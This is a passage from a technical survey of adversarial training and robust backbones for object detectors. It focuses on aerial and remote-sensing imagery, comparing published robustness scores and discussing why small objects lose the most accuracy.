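The paper doesn't report the hardened detectors' accuracy on clean images, so we can't tell how much of it was lost to gain the extra robustness. It also isn't clear that this training protects against missed objects. The objectness loss penalizes both low scores on real objects and high scores on empty ground, and in Choi and Tian's examples the attack mainly filled the image with false boxes. Someone who wants to hide a truck would raise only the part of the loss for real objects. A developer worried about missed vehicles should probably add that attack to both training and testing.

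### Keeping clean and attacked images apart

All these methods lower accuracy on clean images, and Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) investigated why in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*. They took a detector already hardened with MTD, trained it for a few more steps on clean images, and found that its loss rose on most attacked images. The effect was even stronger in reverse, when they trained on attacked images and measured the loss on clean ones. They also compared the weight updates from clean and attacked images and found that some pointed in opposite directions in the first few layers.

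Zhang and Wang found that attacking the class loss and attacking the box loss change an image's pixels in conflicting ways. Dong and colleagues found a separate conflict in the network's weights, which no choice of attack loss can remove as long as the same weights have to handle both clean and adversarial images.

Their detector, RobustDet, therefore uses different weights for clean and attacked images. It stores several versions of each convolution kernel, the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides over the image. Before detection starts, a discriminator looks at the image and outputs M numbers $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$ that add up to 1. The detector then mixes its kernels $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ in those proportions:

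$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,\theta_i$$

Suppose a kernel has two versions, and one of its weights is 0.5 in the version for clean images and 0.1 in the version for attacked ones. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 and 0.1, the detector uses a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. If it outputs 0.1 and 0.9, the weight is 0.14. During training, another component is trained to reconstruct the clean image from the detector's features, which pushes an attacked image's features towards those of the clean original.

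RobustDet relies on its discriminator, so an attacker who fools it can get an attacked image processed with weights meant for clean ones. Dong and colleagues anticipated this and trained the discriminator to keep its outputs for clean and attacked images well apart, but PGD with smaller steps still fooled it, as described earlier. This failure is evidence against the remedy but not necessarily against the diagnosis of conflict, because the conflict was measured on a different detector.

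Det-AdvProp separates clean and attacked images only during training, so an attacker has no switch between them to manipulate. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale features using averages gathered during training. Det-AdvProp keeps one set of averages for clean images and another for attacked ones, and discards the second set when training ends. With a budget of 1, this raised the clean mAP of a mid-sized EfficientDet from 46.8% to 47.6%, while adversarial training by Zhang and Wang's method lowered it to 45.3%. Chen and colleagues developed Det-AdvProp for accuracy and for natural disturbances such as noise and blur. They did not show that it withstands PGD at a budget of 8, so these figures don't justify using it as a defence.

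### The same attack on every method

The published scores are hard to compare because each group used its own training setup and its own attacks. Li and colleagues trained MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training in the same way on PASCAL VOC and tested them with the same attacks, using a budget of 8 and 20 PGD steps of size 2. Every detector began with an ordinary backbone and had already learned to detect objects in clean VOC images. These are the AP50 scores for Faster R-CNN:

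| Training | Clean images | Class attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MTD | 60.0% | 18.2% | 39.7% | 20.7% |
| CWAT | 58.2% | 19.1% | 39.8% | 20.8% |
| Plain adversarial training | 58.5% | 19.0% | 40.3% | 21.8% |

The three hardened detectors are within about 1 point of each other under every attack. MTD has the best clean accuracy by 1.5 points and the lowest score under the class attack, while plain training does best under the box and combined attacks. The results on SSD are just as close. Under the class attack, MTD scores 19.6%, CWAT 21.0% and plain training 20.7%. These results don't show the large advantage over plain training that Zhang and Wang reported for MTD.

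All three methods lowered clean AP50 by 20 to 22 points compared with ordinary training. With MTD, the clean score of Zhang and Wang's SSD fell about 24 points, from 72.1% to 48.0%. Dong and colleagues report a drop of nearly 30 points because they compare the 48.0% with their own undefended SSD, which scored 77.5%.

Adversarial training also protects box predictions more than class predictions. Dong and colleagues saw the same difference in SSD, where attacks raised the class loss far more than the box loss. A new loss that improves robustness only to box attacks would therefore do little to improve a detector's worst-case score.

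Ordinary training choices had larger effects than the specialized losses. Li and colleagues also ran plain adversarial training on a Faster R-CNN that started from an ordinary classifier, with no prior detection training. It reached 44.6% on clean images and 15.7% under the class attack. Starting from a detector already trained on clean VOC images raised these scores to 58.5% and 19.0%. With the classifier start, changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, raised the score under attack from 15.7% to 18.3%. Longer training helped only slightly, and the gains levelled off even with ten times as much. A reported 2-point gain from a new loss is therefore hard to attribute to the loss unless both detectors had the same starting weights, optimizer and length of training.

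There are two reasons not to dismiss specialized losses entirely. First, Li and colleagues may not have tested MTD exactly as Zhang and Wang described it. In Li and colleagues' formula, the attack raises the larger of the two losses for each object separately, whereas Zhang and Wang compute two attacked images and keep one. If the code follows the formula, the result applies to a close variant of MTD.

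The other reason is that VOC images don't represent aerial ones well. The VOC training set has 40,058 objects in 16,551 images, or 2.4 per image, while DOTA-v1.0 has 67 per image. CWAT addresses the problem of a single class or object crowding out the rest, which is unlikely with so few objects. CWAT's small gain over MTD on COCO suggests that class weighting could help more on a tile with hundreds of cars and one helicopter.

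Plain adversarial training on the total loss is the sensible starting point because it is simpler and nothing in the VOC comparison clearly beats it. The total must include the objectness loss if the detector has one. Class weighting is worth trying when a rare class matters, as long as the developer compares it with plain training from the same starting weights and reports AP for that class. The choice of backbone deserves more effort than the choice of loss, since Li and colleagues gained far more by starting from an adversarially trained backbone.

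## Starting from a robust classifier, and how much of its robustness carries over

Developers usually build a detector around a backbone already trained to classify images. If the backbone was also trained to withstand attacks, the detector may keep some of its robustness. The backbone for an aerial detector could be trained on everyday photographs or on overhead images. There is much better evidence for using everyday photographs, although overhead images seem a better match for the task.

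### Robust training on overhead scenes

Huang and Hu (2026), in *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, note that scene classifiers, which give a whole image tile one label, typically need much less annotation than detectors. The two datasets that recur in robustness work are UC Merced (UCM), with 2,100 images in 21 classes, and AID, with 10,000 images in 30 classes. Huang and Hu consider UCM too small for deep learning.

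In an early study of attacks on scene classifiers, published in 2020, Xu, Du and Zhang found that adversarial examples easily fool the best networks for high-resolution overhead images, according to *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*. Mei and colleagues later ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, on ordinary classifiers trained on AID, and even the best had an accuracy below 0.05%.

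Adversarial training is the usual defence here too, but small datasets make it difficult. A classifier can learn to resist attacks on its training images and still fail on attacked images it has never seen. *On Adversarial Robust Generalization of DNNs for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies robust generalization, the ability to resist attacks on new images.

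Researchers have tried to make better use of the few labelled images, or to train without labels. *Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training* adds a network that removes the perturbation from attacked images, which gives the classifier better examples to learn from. It reports stronger resistance than other defences to several attacks on UCM and AID. *Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification by Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* computes its training attacks without labels, so it can use any overhead image. *Towards Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Images* (2025) reports improvements of 21.34% against AutoAttack and 2.68% on clean images, but hyperspectral images have hundreds of narrow spectral bands, and most detectors take only three.

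### Starting weights pass on their weaknesses

Fine-tuned detectors may share the weaknesses of the public model they started from. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* tested whether fine-tuned scene classifiers do. The attacker has only the public model and 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled everyday pictures. The attacker selects 12 of the model's output features that tend to vary together, computes one perturbation that pushes each feature to about ten standard deviations above its usual value, and adds it to every overhead image.

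With a budget of 16, this attack reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier from 94.5% to 14.4% on UCM and from 90.4% to 6.8% on AID. The attacker used neither the final classifier nor any overhead images. Perturbations computed on a different public model reduced accuracy less. The UCM classifier kept 39.0% accuracy when the attacker used the smaller ResNet-18, and 64.2% with VGG11, an older design.

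The experiment favours the attacker because the victim models kept nearly all of the public model's weights, with only the last layer or last few layers retrained. Detector developers usually retrain much more. Still, if weaknesses carry over to a new task, robustness might also carry over.

### Why a robust scene classifier isn't yet a robust detector

A scene classifier outputs no boxes, so its training doesn't train it to resist attacks that move or shrink them. It can also rely on the whole scene. For example, it can recognize an airport from the runways and terminal, so it can give the right label under attack even if its features no longer represent the aircraft.

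Pooling adds to the problem. ResNet and many other classifiers average the final feature grid before choosing a label:

$$z = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u=1}^{H}\sum_{v=1}^{W}F_{u,v}$$

Here $F_{u,v}$ is the feature vector of one grid cell, and H and W are the grid's height and width. An AID image measures 600 by 600 pixels, so 32-pixel cells give a grid of 19 × 19 = 361 cells. If an attack disturbs only the cell that contains an aircraft, the average changes by 1/361 of that disturbance, and the classifier's label probably stays the same. A detector uses that cell directly, so it may miss the aircraft.

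The detector's neck, which combines feature grids of different resolutions, and its heads, which predict classes and boxes, are added after the classifier is trained and can introduce weaknesses of their own. The neck also uses features from the backbone's earlier layers, which the classifier's training protects only indirectly.

All this is inference from how the networks work. The closest test uses natural disturbances instead of attacks. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, built classifiers for AID and detectors for DIOR on the same eight backbones. All eight come from foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad data for many later tasks. The team then degraded the images in 12 ways, including cloud, motion blur and compression, at five levels of severity. These are the results for four of the backbones, with accuracy for the classifiers and mAP for the detectors:

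| Backbone | Classifier, clean | Classifier, degraded | Detector, clean | Detector, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP, large | 97.4% | 91.8% | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| GeoRSCLIP, smaller | 96.9% | 88.7% | 60.2% | 54.7% |
| SatMAE++ | 91.4% | 67.5% | 65.2% | 59.5% |
| Scale-MAE | 75.8% | 50.3% | 70.2% | 63.2% |

Scale-MAE was the worst of the eight classifiers on degraded images, but its detector was within a point of the best. The smaller GeoRSCLIP came fourth among the classifiers and last among the detectors. Across all eight, the rank correlation between classification and detection scores on degraded images is only 0.19, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

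The models' pretraining probably explains part of this. GeoRSCLIP learned to match images with text, which rewards a grasp of the whole scene, while Scale-MAE learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images, which rewards local detail. Classification also used a single linear layer on top of the backbone and DIOR used a full detector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. It does show that a scene-classification score is a poor guide for choosing a detector's backbone.

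### The recipe that starts from a robust backbone

Li and colleagues, whose comparison of training losses found little difference between them, got much larger gains by changing the starting point. Their recipe has two steps:

1. Start from a backbone that has already gone through adversarial training as an ImageNet classifier.
2. Train the whole detector on attacked images, using the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate for the backbone one tenth as large as for the other parts.

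A low learning rate makes each weight update smaller, which keeps the backbone close to its robust starting weights. The second step used the "free" method of adversarial training with four runs per batch, which takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

On PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8, plain adversarial training without a robust backbone gave Faster R-CNN an AP50 of 58.5% on clean images and 19.0% under the class attack. The recipe raised these scores to 69.7% and 32.2%. An undefended Faster R-CNN scores 80.4% on clean images, so the recipe halves the loss in clean AP50 from about 22 points to 11. Under attack, the detector still loses more than half of its clean AP50.

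Li and colleagues also varied the ingredients separately. SGD, in the table, is an older and simpler optimizer than AdamW.

| Starting point | Optimizer | Backbone learning rate | Clean images | Class attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on clean VOC images | SGD | Full | 58.5% | 19.0% |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | SGD | Full | 64.7% | 29.0% |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | SGD | One tenth | 67.9% | 31.1% |
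| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7% | 32.2% |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | Zero | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| Robust ImageNet backbone | AdamW | Full | 54.2% | 21.2% |

The robust backbone accounts for 10 of the 13.2 points gained under attack. This may understate its value, because the detector in the first row benefited from earlier training on VOC and scored only 15.7% without it.

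The last two rows are the most useful for planning a training run. With the backbone's learning rate set to zero, the backbone keeps its ImageNet weights, and the detector still scores 30.0% under attack. The robustness must therefore come largely from the classifier, although the neck and heads did train on attacked images. With AdamW at the full learning rate, the detector scores 21.2%, barely above the 20.0% that the same optimizer reached without a robust backbone. Training can thus destroy most of the robustness of downloaded weights, even if it uses attacked images throughout.

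The exact rate matters little as long as it is low. Rates from one hundredth to one tenth of the standard value gave 30.8% to 32.2% under the class attack, while one fifth gave 28.5%.

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes three or four times as much computation as ordinary training, but several groups have published their weights, so most developers can skip it.

SSD gained less from the recipe, rising from 20.7% to 25.2% under the class attack. Li and colleagues attribute Faster R-CNN's larger gain to its higher input resolution, 1,000 by 600 pixels compared with SSD's 300 by 300. If they are right, a developer who shrinks aerial tiles to save computation may lose some of the benefit of a robust backbone.

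### How much of the robustness reaches the detector

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO with a budget of 4 and three quite different designs: Faster R-CNN, the anchor-free FCOS, and DN-DETR, a descendant of DETR. Replacing the ordinary backbone with a robust one raised AP50 under the class attack by 6.9, 7.5 and 9.3 points respectively. They then tried ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network about as large as ResNet-50, with two sets of weights from different adversarial training runs. The first column of figures gives the backbone's accuracy as an ImageNet classifier under AutoAttack, and the others give the detectors' AP50 under the class attack:

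| Robust backbone | ImageNet classifier | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 27.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T, first run | 44.4% | 29.8% | 29.5% | 28.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, second run | 48.8% | 32.4% | 31.7% | 32.0% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the classifier gains 12.4 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet, and the detectors gain 6.9, 6.5 and 4.3 points of AP50 under attack, roughly a third to a half of a point for each point the classifier gains. This ratio is rough because it comes from only three backbones, and accuracy and AP50 are different measures. But the two ConvNeXt-T rows use the same network, so the difference between them must come from the adversarial training on ImageNet. Between those two rows, the classifier gains 4.4 points and the detectors gain between 2.2 and 3.1.

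The robust backbone helped small objects least, which is less encouraging for aerial images. With Faster R-CNN, it raised AP under the class attack by 6.7 points for large objects but only 1.5 for small ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the backbone matters so much because a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best to suppress it early. They checked this on a ResNet-50 classifier by adversarially training half of its layers and freezing the rest. Accuracy under PGD was 38.6% when they trained the half nearest the input and 9.9% when they trained the half nearest the output. If detectors behave the same way, even well-trained heads can't repair features that an attack has already corrupted.

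This also suggests giving the backbone a larger share of a fixed amount of compute. When Li and colleagues added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and shrank the heads, Faster R-CNN gained about one point on both clean and attacked images and ran at the same speed.

Li and colleagues also found that attacks transfer more easily between detectors that share a backbone. Public robust weights therefore help attackers too, but the scores in the tables already account for this because they come from white-box attacks.

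### Robust pre-training on overhead images

The recipe's one obvious gap for aerial use is that VOC and COCO contain ground-level photographs. In *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2024) also moved adversarial training into the pre-training stage, but designed their method, SASS (structured adversarial self-supervised pre-training), for overhead detection.

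SASS builds on masked image modelling, in which a network learns, without labels, to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. SASS adds a structured attack to this training, so the network learns its features from attacked images. It also changes how the method samples and hides parts of the image, to suit transformer backbones that build features at several resolutions, as most detectors do.

Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier pre-training methods on three datasets. They also report that SASS improves both clean accuracy and robustness, whether or not the detector later trains on attacked images. Improving both is plausible, since Li and colleagues' backbone also did so compared with other adversarially trained detectors. But its clean accuracy stayed well below that of an undefended detector, so a gain in clean accuracy means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

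The claim about skipping adversarial fine-tuning needs a harder test, namely a small-step white-box attack on the class loss, run on the detector after fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a high learning rate erased most of the backbone's robustness even though the detector trained on attacked images. Ordinary fine-tuning does not train the network to preserve robustness. The detector might still score slightly higher under attack than an undefended one, but that would not make it safe to use.

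### ImageNet or overhead images

A robust classifier trained on ImageNet may be a better starting point for detection than one trained on scene labels, even though ImageNet's pictures look nothing like satellite images. ImageNet labels mostly name a single object that fills much of the picture, so a robust classifier has to keep the features of objects stable. A scene label often depends on the layout of the ground instead.

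The argument for training a backbone to be robust on overhead images depends on the learning rate. VOC photographs resemble those in ImageNet, so an ImageNet backbone needs little adjustment and a low rate is enough. Aerial images show objects from above, at any angle and often only a few pixels wide. If the backbone has to change more to recognise them, a developer must choose between a low rate that limits clean accuracy and a high rate that erases robustness. A backbone that learned its robustness from overhead images would need less adjustment. However, the scene classifiers in the transfer-learning study reached about 90% accuracy or more with nearly unchanged ImageNet features, so the two kinds of image may differ less than they appear to. Detection may still require more adjustment, because recognising a harbour is easier than finding every boat in it.

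The amount of data available used to be another argument for ImageNet, but large overhead datasets have weakened it. Huang and Hu list MEET, a 2025 dataset with 1.03 million labelled overhead images in 80 classes, and RS5M, which has 5 million images paired with text. MEET's labels describe scenes, and each pixel covers 1 metre of ground, so a car is less than 5 pixels long. Adversarial training on MEET might therefore suit a detector for airports and large ships better than one for vehicles.

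Foundation models for overhead images are convenient because they are ready to download, but they are not a substitute for robust backbones. The eight in *REOBench* learned by reconstructing images or matching them with text, without adversarial training, and their scores measure resistance to cloud and blur. Attackers have also targeted related models that answer questions about overhead images. *GeoThreat* (2026) presents an attack designed to push such models towards an answer the attacker chooses, and to transfer between models.

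A fair comparison would train the same detector on DOTA from a robust ImageNet backbone, from an ordinary overhead foundation model, and from a backbone with SASS or similar pre-training. All three should get the same adversarial fine-tuning, with several learning rates for the backbone, including zero. Without such results for their own imagery, developers should probably start from the robust ImageNet backbone, since its gains have held up under strong white-box attacks on several detector designs. They should first train with the backbone frozen, which takes the least compute and tests whether the ImageNet features suit the aerial images. The frozen model's score under attack is then a baseline that later fine-tuning should beat.

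## What adversarial training has achieved on remote-sensing datasets

Adversarial training has so far made detectors for overhead images only slightly more robust. In the best-documented case, a ship detector scored about 83% on clean images but less than 20% under attack. Few groups seem to have trained detectors on attacked overhead images, and their results are hard to compare with the stronger results on everyday photographs.

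### A detector for ships, aircraft and vehicles

The most detailed results date from 2023, when a group of researchers adapted RobustDet to overhead images. RobustDet mixes several stored versions of each convolution kernel to suit the image, and Dong and colleagues gave each version a single weight, $\pi_i$. The 2023 detector uses multi-dimensional adversarial convolution (MAConv), which also adjusts the parts of each kernel separately:

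$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,\big(a_i^{\text{out}}\odot a_i^{\text{in}}\odot a_i^{\text{pos}}\odot\theta_i\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one stored kernel, and ⊙ means multiplying along the matching dimension. A 3 × 3 kernel with 64 input and 128 output channels gets 9 position weights, 64 input weights and 128 output weights. A small side network computes these weights from the average of each feature channel. The detector can therefore reduce the weight of a single channel that an attack has disturbed instead of switching to a different kernel. This also saves memory by reducing the number of trainable parameters from 114.7 million to 41.6 million.

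The second change is a consistency loss. Like RobustDet, the detector learns to reconstruct the clean image from its features. The new loss penalises differences between the class probabilities that the detector predicts for the reconstruction and for the original. This encourages the detector to recover the details that matter for recognising the ship, even if some pixels are wrong. Training uses both clean and attacked images and, like Zhang and Wang's method, keeps the stronger of a class attack and a box attack.

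The researchers built this into SSD and trained it separately on three datasets. HRSC2016, the ship dataset, provided 436 images for training and 444 for testing. UCAS-AOD provided 1,110 and 400, and DIOR 11,725 and 11,738. They ran 20-step PGD with a budget of 8, first on the class loss and then on the box loss. They also used two other attacks: CWA, the class-weighted attack from CWAT, and DAG, which gives each candidate box a wrong label and alters the image until the detector prefers that label. These are the mAP scores on HRSC2016:

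| Detector | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | CWA | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDet | 81.0% | 10.9% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 13.5% |
| MAConv with consistency loss | 83.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% | 15.7% | 19.5% |

The new detector scores higher in every column, by 4.5 to 5.9 points under attack, but attacks still reduce its score by more than three quarters. Changing the backbone from VGG16 to the more modern ResNet-50 hardly helped. Under attack, an SSD with ResNet-50 scored 12.2% to 14.8% with RobustDet's convolutions and 16.5% to 18.6% with MAConv.

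It isn't clear how much each of the two changes contributes. Replacing only the convolutions added 3.6 to 4.1 points under attack, most of the total gain. Yet without the consistency loss, the detector scored only 10% to 14%, about the same as RobustDet. The reported 35.87% improvement from the consistency loss under DAG is presumably relative, since a gain of 36 points would put the detector above 45%, and it scores 19.5%.

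Scores this low may also overstate how well both detectors work. The researchers used the PASCAL VOC version of mAP, which has more than one form. The 2007 form averages the best precision at 11 levels of recall, from 0% to 100%. If a detector's most confident box is correct, precision at the first level is 100%, so AP is at least 1/11, or 9.1%, even if the detector finds no other ship. If the researchers used this form, RobustDet's 10.9% could be close to total failure. Attacks can push the score below 9.1% by making a false alarm the most confident box, and an undefended SSD fell as low as 1.36% on UCAS-AOD.

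On UCAS-AOD, the new detector beat RobustDet by up to 4.3 points under attack. On DIOR, it gained 2.3 points on clean images and only 1.3 to 1.6 under attack. DIOR has 27 times as many training images as HRSC2016, so a shortage of images can't fully explain the smaller gain. DIOR also has 20 classes, while HRSC2016 has one, and the researchers note that small objects with few examples remained hard to detect. They conclude that accuracy under attack is still too low for practical use.

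### Why the real scores may be lower

The 2023 study used the same evaluation settings as earlier robust detectors, including RobustDet, to make the comparison fair. But RobustDet later failed a stronger test with smaller PGD steps. If the 2023 study also used the larger steps, its attacks may have done much less damage than PGD can.

There are two more reasons to doubt the 2023 figures. MAConv computes its weights from the image, as RobustDet does, so small PGD steps might steer these weights before the detector reacts to the attack. The new detector's clean accuracy on HRSC2016 is also close to that of an undefended SSD, which was a warning sign with RobustDet. Neither reason refutes the figures, because MAConv weights its kernels differently and may not fail as RobustDet did. The researchers published their code, so a tester could check by rerunning PGD with steps of 2.

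On everyday photographs, Li and colleagues' hardened Faster R-CNN resisted the box attack far better than the class attack, but in the ship tests the two attacks did nearly equal damage. Ships moored side by side may partly explain this, because the researchers saw attacks shift the boxes of densely packed ships until the boxes overlapped. A stronger box attack could therefore lower the scores further.

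Dai et al. (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, present an attack on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 that deforms predicted boxes. They argue that the usual box loss doesn't deform boxes enough, partly because one of its terms depends only on the ratio of width to height, so it doesn't change if a predicted box shrinks from 40 by 20 pixels to 20 by 10. Their attack adds a loss that lengthens the side that is already too long compared with the true box and shortens the other. For example, if a 40 by 20 box becomes 60 by 10 around the same centre, its IoU with the original is 400/1,000, or 0.4, and the detection no longer counts as correct.

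In Dai et al.'s best result, the added loss reduced a detector's accuracy from 3.08% under the ordinary attack to 0.8%. The difference is small because the ordinary attack had already broken the undefended detector. It could be larger against a hardened detector, whose boxes usually resist ordinary attacks better, but this has not been tested. They also found that attacks designed for YOLO on everyday photographs were weaker than expected on overhead images. A developer who borrows an attack from work on street scenes should therefore retune it before trusting the score.

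### Training for several losses and classes on DIOR

In *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine three ideas that earlier researchers had tested mostly on everyday photographs. Their training attack targets the class and box losses as well as the confidence loss, which Choi and Tian had found to be the weak point of YOLOv4. A class-aware loss balances robustness between common and rare classes, much as CWAT does.

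DIOR is a better test of class balancing than PASCAL VOC because it has about 8 objects per image, more than three times as many. Ci and colleagues tested their method on both datasets and report "substantial improvements" in mAP under PGD, better resistance to white-box and black-box attacks, and high accuracy on clean images.

The result suggests that the method is worth trying on overhead images, but it doesn't show that the method beats plain adversarial training. Showing that would require repeating Li and colleagues' like-for-like comparison on DIOR.

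### Whether robustness to attacks helps in new places

Most operators of overhead detectors worry more about new terrain than about attackers. A detector trained on one city often does badly in another, where roofs, roads and light look different. If adversarial training also helped with this problem, it might be worth using even for operators who don't expect attacks.

Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021), in *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing*, tested this idea and found little support for it. They trained networks to mark the pixels that belong to buildings, using the AIRS aerial dataset, and tested them on AIRS and on images of the German town of Vaihingen. One network had ordinary training, a second had adversarial training with one-step attacks at a budget of 2, and a third had ordinary training with images from two more datasets. The scores are the IoU between the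 marked area and the true building area:

| Training | AIRS, clean | AIRS, attacked | Vaihingen, clean | Vaihingen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 63% | 58% | 44% |
| Adversarial | 72% | 68% | 62% | 54% |
| Ordinary, with extra data | 85% | 77% | 80% | 69% |

Adversarial training roughly halved the average damage from attacks, from 12.5 points to 6. In the new town, it raised the clean score by 4 points, while the extra images raised it by 22, to 80%. That matched the score of a network trained on images from the same dataset as the Vaihingen test. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks and robustness to new places are uncorrelated. That conclusion is a little strong, because they tested only one pair of places and the adversarially trained network did gain slightly. But for someone who only wants a model to work in a new town, labelling more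 images is clearly the better choice.

The network with extra data had no defence and lost 8 to 11 points under attack, but it still scored highest because its clean score was much higher. The attack was weak, however, and one with a budget of 8 and many steps would probably have erased that lead.

They couldn't repeat the test of new places with object detectors, because these failed almost completely when they moved to another dataset. Instead, they tested SSD on new images from the same dataset, to see whether the defence reduced overfitting. To save computation, they replaced adversarial training with a penalty on how strongly the network's features respond to pixel changes:

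$$\big\|\nabla_x\,\|f(x)-\bar f\|_2^2\,\big\|_1$$

Here f(x) is the last set of features from the backbone and $\bar f$ is their average over the batch. The penalty adds up the absolute gradients of the features' squared distance from that average with respect to all pixel values. In a linear approximation, this sum times ε is the most that an attacker with budget ε could change the squared distance. Training with the penalty therefore limits the effect of small attacks without generating any during training.

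They measured detection with the G-score, the square root of precision times recall. A detector with 80% precision and 45% recall, for example, has a G-score of 60%. These are the results for SSD with two backbones on three sets of aerial images, with the clean score first and the score under a one-step attack with a budget of 2 second:

| Backbone and training | VEDAI | DFC | ISPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
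| VGG, ordinary | 53 / 30 | 66 / 51 | 78 / 66 |
| VGG, with penalty | 53 / 36 | 65 / 57 | 80 / 74 |
| VGG, with extra data | 62 / 31 | 71 / 49 | 85 / 64 |
| ResNet, ordinary | 39 / 22 | 60 / 24 | 80 / 50 |
| ResNet, with penalty | 43 / 20 | 49 / 29 | 81 / 69 |
| ResNet, with extra data | 57 / 21 | 65 / 26 | 82 / 52 |

With VGG, the penalty raised the score under attack by 6 to 8 points and barely changed the clean score. With ResNet, the effect under attack varied much more, from a loss of 2 points on VEDAI to a gain of 19 on ISPRS. On DFC, the penalty lowered the ResNet detector's clean score by 11 points, although Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues say it had no effect on clean data. Extra data improved every detector's clean score but barely changed the scores under attack.

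Even the undefended detectors kept between 40% and 85% of their clean scores, far more than undefended detectors usually keep under PGD with a budget of 8. The G-score is also unaffected by some attacks on boxes, because a detection counts as correct if its centre lies within 1.5 metres of the true centre. For example, an attack that halves a box's width without moving its centre would lower AP50 but not the G-score.

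### Which results can stand side by side

Robustness research has used overhead images more often since 2025, but much of the new work tests something other than adversarial training against faint changes. *NIRNet* (2025) makes detectors more robust to cloud and gains 2.16 points of mAP over Oriented R-CNN, a strong detector for oriented boxes, on a hazy version of DIOR. *ColorFD* (2026) attacks aircraft detectors trained on DIOR and measures how many of the 407 aircraft in 100 images the detectors then miss, but it does not report how well a defence works. ARMOR, by Wang and colleagues, defends against patches on car roofs rather than faint changes.

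| Work | Test images | What the attacker or weather changes | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAConv detector | HRSC2016, UCAS-AOD, DIOR | The whole image, faintly, with a PGD budget of 8 | mAP of a defended detector |
| Ci and colleagues | DIOR, PASCAL VOC | The whole image, faintly | mAP of a defended detector |
| Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues | VEDAI, DFC, ISPRS | The whole image, faintly, in one step with a budget of 2 | G-score of a defended detector |
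| Wang and colleagues | One side street | A patch on each car's roof | Confidence and AP of a defended detector |
| *NIRNet* | Hazy-DIOR, DOTA-Cloud | Cloud and haze | mAP without an attacker |
| *ColorFD* | 407 aircraft from DIOR | The appearance of the aircraft or scene | Damage to undefended detectors |

Scores from different rows can't be used to rank the defences. Comparisons are fair only within a study, such as MAConv against RobustDet on the same ship images, or SSD with and without the gradient penalty. There seem to be no published scores on DOTA or VisDrone for adversarially trained detectors under a strong white-box attack on the whole image, which is a serious gap for anyone who needs oriented boxes or works with drone images.

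The detectors are also old. SSD dates from 2016 and predicts upright boxes, while the transformers that now lead on DOTA predict oriented ones. Li and colleagues got their best results on everyday photographs from newer detectors with adversarially trained backbones. The low scores on HRSC2016 may therefore be due as much to the detector and its starting weights as to the difficulty of overhead images.

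DIOR is the most practical dataset for starting a better comparison, because the MAConv detector, the method of Ci and colleagues and the box-deformation attack have all been tested on it. A researcher could add plain adversarial training with a robust ImageNet backbone as a third defence, then run small-step PGD and the box-deformation attack on all three.

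## Why small objects lose the most accuracy

Small objects lose a larger share of their accuracy than large ones, both when a detector trains on attacked images and when someone then attacks it. There are five plausible causes: small objects have few pixels, the network reduces them to even fewer feature cells, they depend on fine texture, they match few boxes in training, and small errors in their boxes greatly reduce IoU. Researchers have measured the loss, but nobody seems to have tested any of these causes by changing it while keeping the others fixed. Each explanation is therefore an inference, and the evidence for some is poor.

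### Points lost and shares lost

Li and colleagues provide the best measurements, reporting AP by object size for three detectors on COCO. To harden a detector, they started from a robust backbone and trained on attacked images. The test attacks had a budget of 4, and the scores are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | Training and test | AP_S | AP_M | AP_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
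| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary, clean images | 24.3% | 44.1% | 52.6% |
| | Hardened, clean images | 15.0% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| | Hardened, class attack | 5.6% | 14.9% | 22.2% |
| | Hardened, box attack | 9.7% | 21.3% | 27.7% |
| FCOS | Ordinary, clean images | 26.4% | 45.5% | 54.4% |
| | Hardened, clean images | 16.4% | 33.2% | 40.8% |
| | Hardened, class attack | 6.4% | 16.0% | 22.4% |
| | Hardened, box attack | 14.0% | 29.9% | 36.4% |
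| DN-DETR | Ordinary, clean images | 19.4% | 45.6% | 62.0% |
| | Hardened, clean images | 12.5% | 34.1% | 49.6% |
| | Hardened, class attack | 5.3% | 17.7% | 26.7% |
| | Hardened, box attack | 8.2% | 25.7% | 41.9% |

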